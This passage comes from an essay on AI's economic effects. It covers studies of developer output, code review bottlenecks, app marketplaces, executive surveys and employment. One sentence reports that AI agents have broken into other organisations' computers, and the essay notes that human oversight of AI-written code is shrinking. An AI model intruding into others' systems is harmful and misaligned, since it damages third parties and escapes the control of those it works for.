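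The table shows the estimated effect of adopting all three. A commit is a saved set of related changes, a pull request is a request for colleagues to add changes to the main version of a program, and a release is a version packaged for people to use.

| Measure | Level after adoption, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
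| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

A 180% rise in commits led to only 30% more releases. Demirer and colleagues compared each developer with a similarly active one in the same week a year earlier, because many apparent non-users were probably using AI privately by the time of the study. Some developers may have adopted AI tools because they were starting a busy project, but the two groups' activity had followed similar paths before adoption, so this is less likely to explain the whole effect.

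The gains shrink further by the time software reaches users. The total number of new apps on four large marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, has risen since mid-2025. But total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen on any of the four, and a larger share of new apps fail to find even a modest audience. The extra apps may be worse, or people may need more time to discover them. These data exclude software that firms write for their own use, where some of the benefit could be.

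*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, so the company roughly met its target.

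AI probably caused only part of this increase. In the estimate that He and colleagues prefer, AI made developers 1.46 times as productive by this measure. Two other methods gave gains of only about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows over time. The company bought AI tools without limits on their use, so its gains are probably larger than most firms would get.

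The typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers did not reach the target simply by splitting their work into smaller pieces. They also worked only about one more day a month. But bug fixes rose faster than pull requests as a whole, and He and colleagues couldn't tell how many of the bugs were in new AI-written code. They also had no measure of how useful the additional software was.

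### Why gains shrink on the way to output

People still have to check much of what AI writes. At the company that He and colleagues studied, pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The company coped mostly by having AI review the code. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviewers also commented on fewer of the pull requests.

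Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes, so quality did not obviously suffer. But that measure misses problems that appear later, such as security flaws or code that is hard to maintain. As Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, Anthropic warned investors that human reviewers may not be able to keep up. It also said it was unclear when an AI agent's actions could legally bind the organisation using it. Firms may therefore want a person to approve important decisions even when AI could make them.

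Steps that AI does not do can limit the whole process. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output at one stage and human work at the next, so extra code is a very poor substitute for the human work that follows. In the simplest version of their model, with two equally important inputs, doubling the amount of code raises output by 21%. Ten times as much code raises it by 26%, and no amount of code can raise it much further.

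This ceiling is not permanent. Autocomplete only helped people write code, but Demirer and colleagues find that agents also help with later stages. If AI took over the last steps people still do, a firm could suddenly gain much more from the automation it already had. Small effects today are therefore weak evidence that the next improvement will have a small effect.

Firms also have to invest in new skills and ways of working. In He and colleagues' study, developers produced about 12% more when they started using AI but took about nine months to double their output. The gain was about 44% in code repositories created since 2022 and a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. Most large organisations depend on old software, which they may have to modernise before AI can help them much.

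Computers also took time to raise productivity. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics," a remark quoted in a Fortune article on executives' experience of AI. Firms invested heavily in computers from the 1970s to the 1990s, but this raised productivity only where they also reorganised work and taught people new skills. This makes a delay for AI unsurprising, but it doesn't show that a large gain will follow.

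The app marketplaces suggest another limit. Even if AI could write, test and release every app by itself, people would not have more time to use them. Better apps could still replace worse ones, so the benefit would depend more on quality than quantity.

### What firms and workers report

According to the trade publication People Matters, 89% of the executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey said that AI had made no difference to productivity at their own firms over the past three years, and more than 90% said the same about employment.

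These answers are compatible with large gains for programmers. Suppose that developers make up 5% of a firm's staff and AI makes them 46% more productive. If the firm turned all of this gain into useful output, its overall productivity would rise by only about 2.3%. Its executives could easily miss a change that small among the firm's normal fluctuations.

The survey is also somewhat out of date. Yotzov and colleagues revised their paper in March 2026, and about three-quarters of the revenue Anthropic earned between 2023 and September 2026 came after that month. Executives could not have reported the effects of AI that their firms bought later.

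The same executives expect larger effects over the next three years. On average, they predict that AI will raise productivity at their firms by 1.4% and output by 0.8%, and cut employment by 0.7%. The productivity gain is nearly half a percent a year, which is several times Acemoglu's estimate (this works out at about 0.07% a year) but only about a third of the 1.5 percentage points a year that Briggs and Kodnani thought possible. The three figures don't measure quite the same thing, and the executives' predictions are opinions, mostly from people who had not yet seen any effect.

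So far, the evidence points more to changes in who gets hired than to large job losses. In *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) find little sign that AI will reduce total employment in the near term. Larger companies expect to cut staff because of AI, while smaller ones expect modest increases. Routine clerical jobs are declining, and firms want relatively more people with technical skills.

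Baslandze and colleagues surveyed 734 senior finance executives and asked them directly about changes due to AI, as they explain in a column for RIETI, a Japanese research institute. This avoids having to separate AI's effects from everything else that affects employment, but it relies on executives judging those effects correctly. METR's trial with programmers showed that people can badly misjudge what AI does for them.

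A small change in total employment could also hide larger losses for some groups. A firm that stops hiring graduates for junior jobs may take years to shrink noticeably, but the graduates feel the effect at once. AI would be only one possible cause, because firms also hire fewer juniors when business is slow or when remote work makes it harder to train them. The results from He and colleagues do not suggest that AI is useful only to senior staff. At the company they studied, ordinary engineers produced 27% more after adopting AI and senior engineers 42% more, a difference that was not statistically significant. The study did not cover hiring.

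Workers are more optimistic than their employers. In Yotzov and colleagues' survey, employees expected AI to increase employment at their firms by 0.5% over three years. That would mean five more jobs at a firm with 1,000 staff, while the executives' prediction would mean seven fewer.

### Benefits and harms outside the output figures

Output statistics mostly cover what people pay for, so they miss much of the benefit to the roughly 1.1 billion people who use ChatGPT without paying. If each of them valued it at an illustrative $5 a month, the benefit would be $66 billion a year. Free AI can even lower measured output. Someone who writes a legal letter with ChatGPT instead of paying a lawyer may be better off, but output statistics no longer include the lawyer's fee.

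Many people now use ChatGPT to look things up. OpenAI says ChatGPT's search volume is about 20% of Google's. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*, OpenAI counts every question that leads ChatGPT to search the web, but it has not explained where its figure for Google came from. An outside estimate based on mid-2025 data was lower, at about 12%. A better answer to a health question could matter a great deal to the person asking, but neither figure measures how often ChatGPT gives one.

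Scientific results are also hard to value. The algorithms that FunSearch and AlphaEvolve discovered, or a new mathematical proof, add almost nothing to measured output when researchers publish them, although some may turn out to be very useful. Output statistics miss harms too. AI agents have broken into other organisations' computers, and the money spent repairing the damage can even count as extra output.

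### What GPT-4 could have done alone

Most of these effects come from systems much stronger than GPT-4. Today's coding agents use tools much like those GPT-4 had in 2023 but run on far better models, so tools alone cannot explain their achievements.

Demirer and colleagues' results give some idea of what weaker models could do. Autocomplete, which first became widely available in 2022, raised releases by about 10%. Agents that work alongside developers raised them by about another 20%, and later tools account for most of the total increase. The 10% doesn't isolate the effect of 2022 models, because the models behind autocomplete also improved.

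He and colleagues tried to separate the effect of better models from that of experience with AI, but could not. Three important models came out during their study, while developers were learning to use AI and using it more each month. As a check, they tested for the effect of an imaginary model release in August 2025. It appeared to have as large an effect as the real releases, so they could not tell from the timing of the gains which model, if any, had caused them.

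AI helped to build the stronger models, which is a further complication. Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September 2026. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* reports that the company's prospectus also lists its growing use of AI in research as a risk, because capabilities might advance faster than safeguards. Cunningham and colleagues want companies to publish the share of technical advances that AI produced, a more direct measure of its contribution than its share of the code.

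Much of the improvement probably did not depend on help from AI. The best score on Epoch AI's index rose by about 41 points between GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra, and about 24 of those points came by August 2025, before the acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic. AI's contribution is harder to rule out for the newest models, which also bring in most of Anthropic's revenue.

Customers' spending also helps to pay for stronger models. Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing power and infrastructure, and it needs money from both customers and investors to pay for this. GPT-4 might have kept becoming more useful even if nobody had built a better model, as Eloundou and colleagues expected, but nobody has tested this because developers never stopped releasing better models.

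The evidence therefore supports only part of what the doubters expected. AI has spread widely and earned a lot of money without an explosion, and it has greatly changed one large profession. Its measured effect on the whole economy is still modest, far smaller than the change Cotton-Barratt thought possible, which was on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Surveys of firms fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view that organisations adapt slowly, although AI sales have grown very fast for a technology whose effects they expect to take decades. Brooks's more cautious prediction, that AI would be useful mainly where a person checks the results, has been the most accurate so far. In software, where AI has had its clearest effects, checking the results is now one of the main things holding it back.
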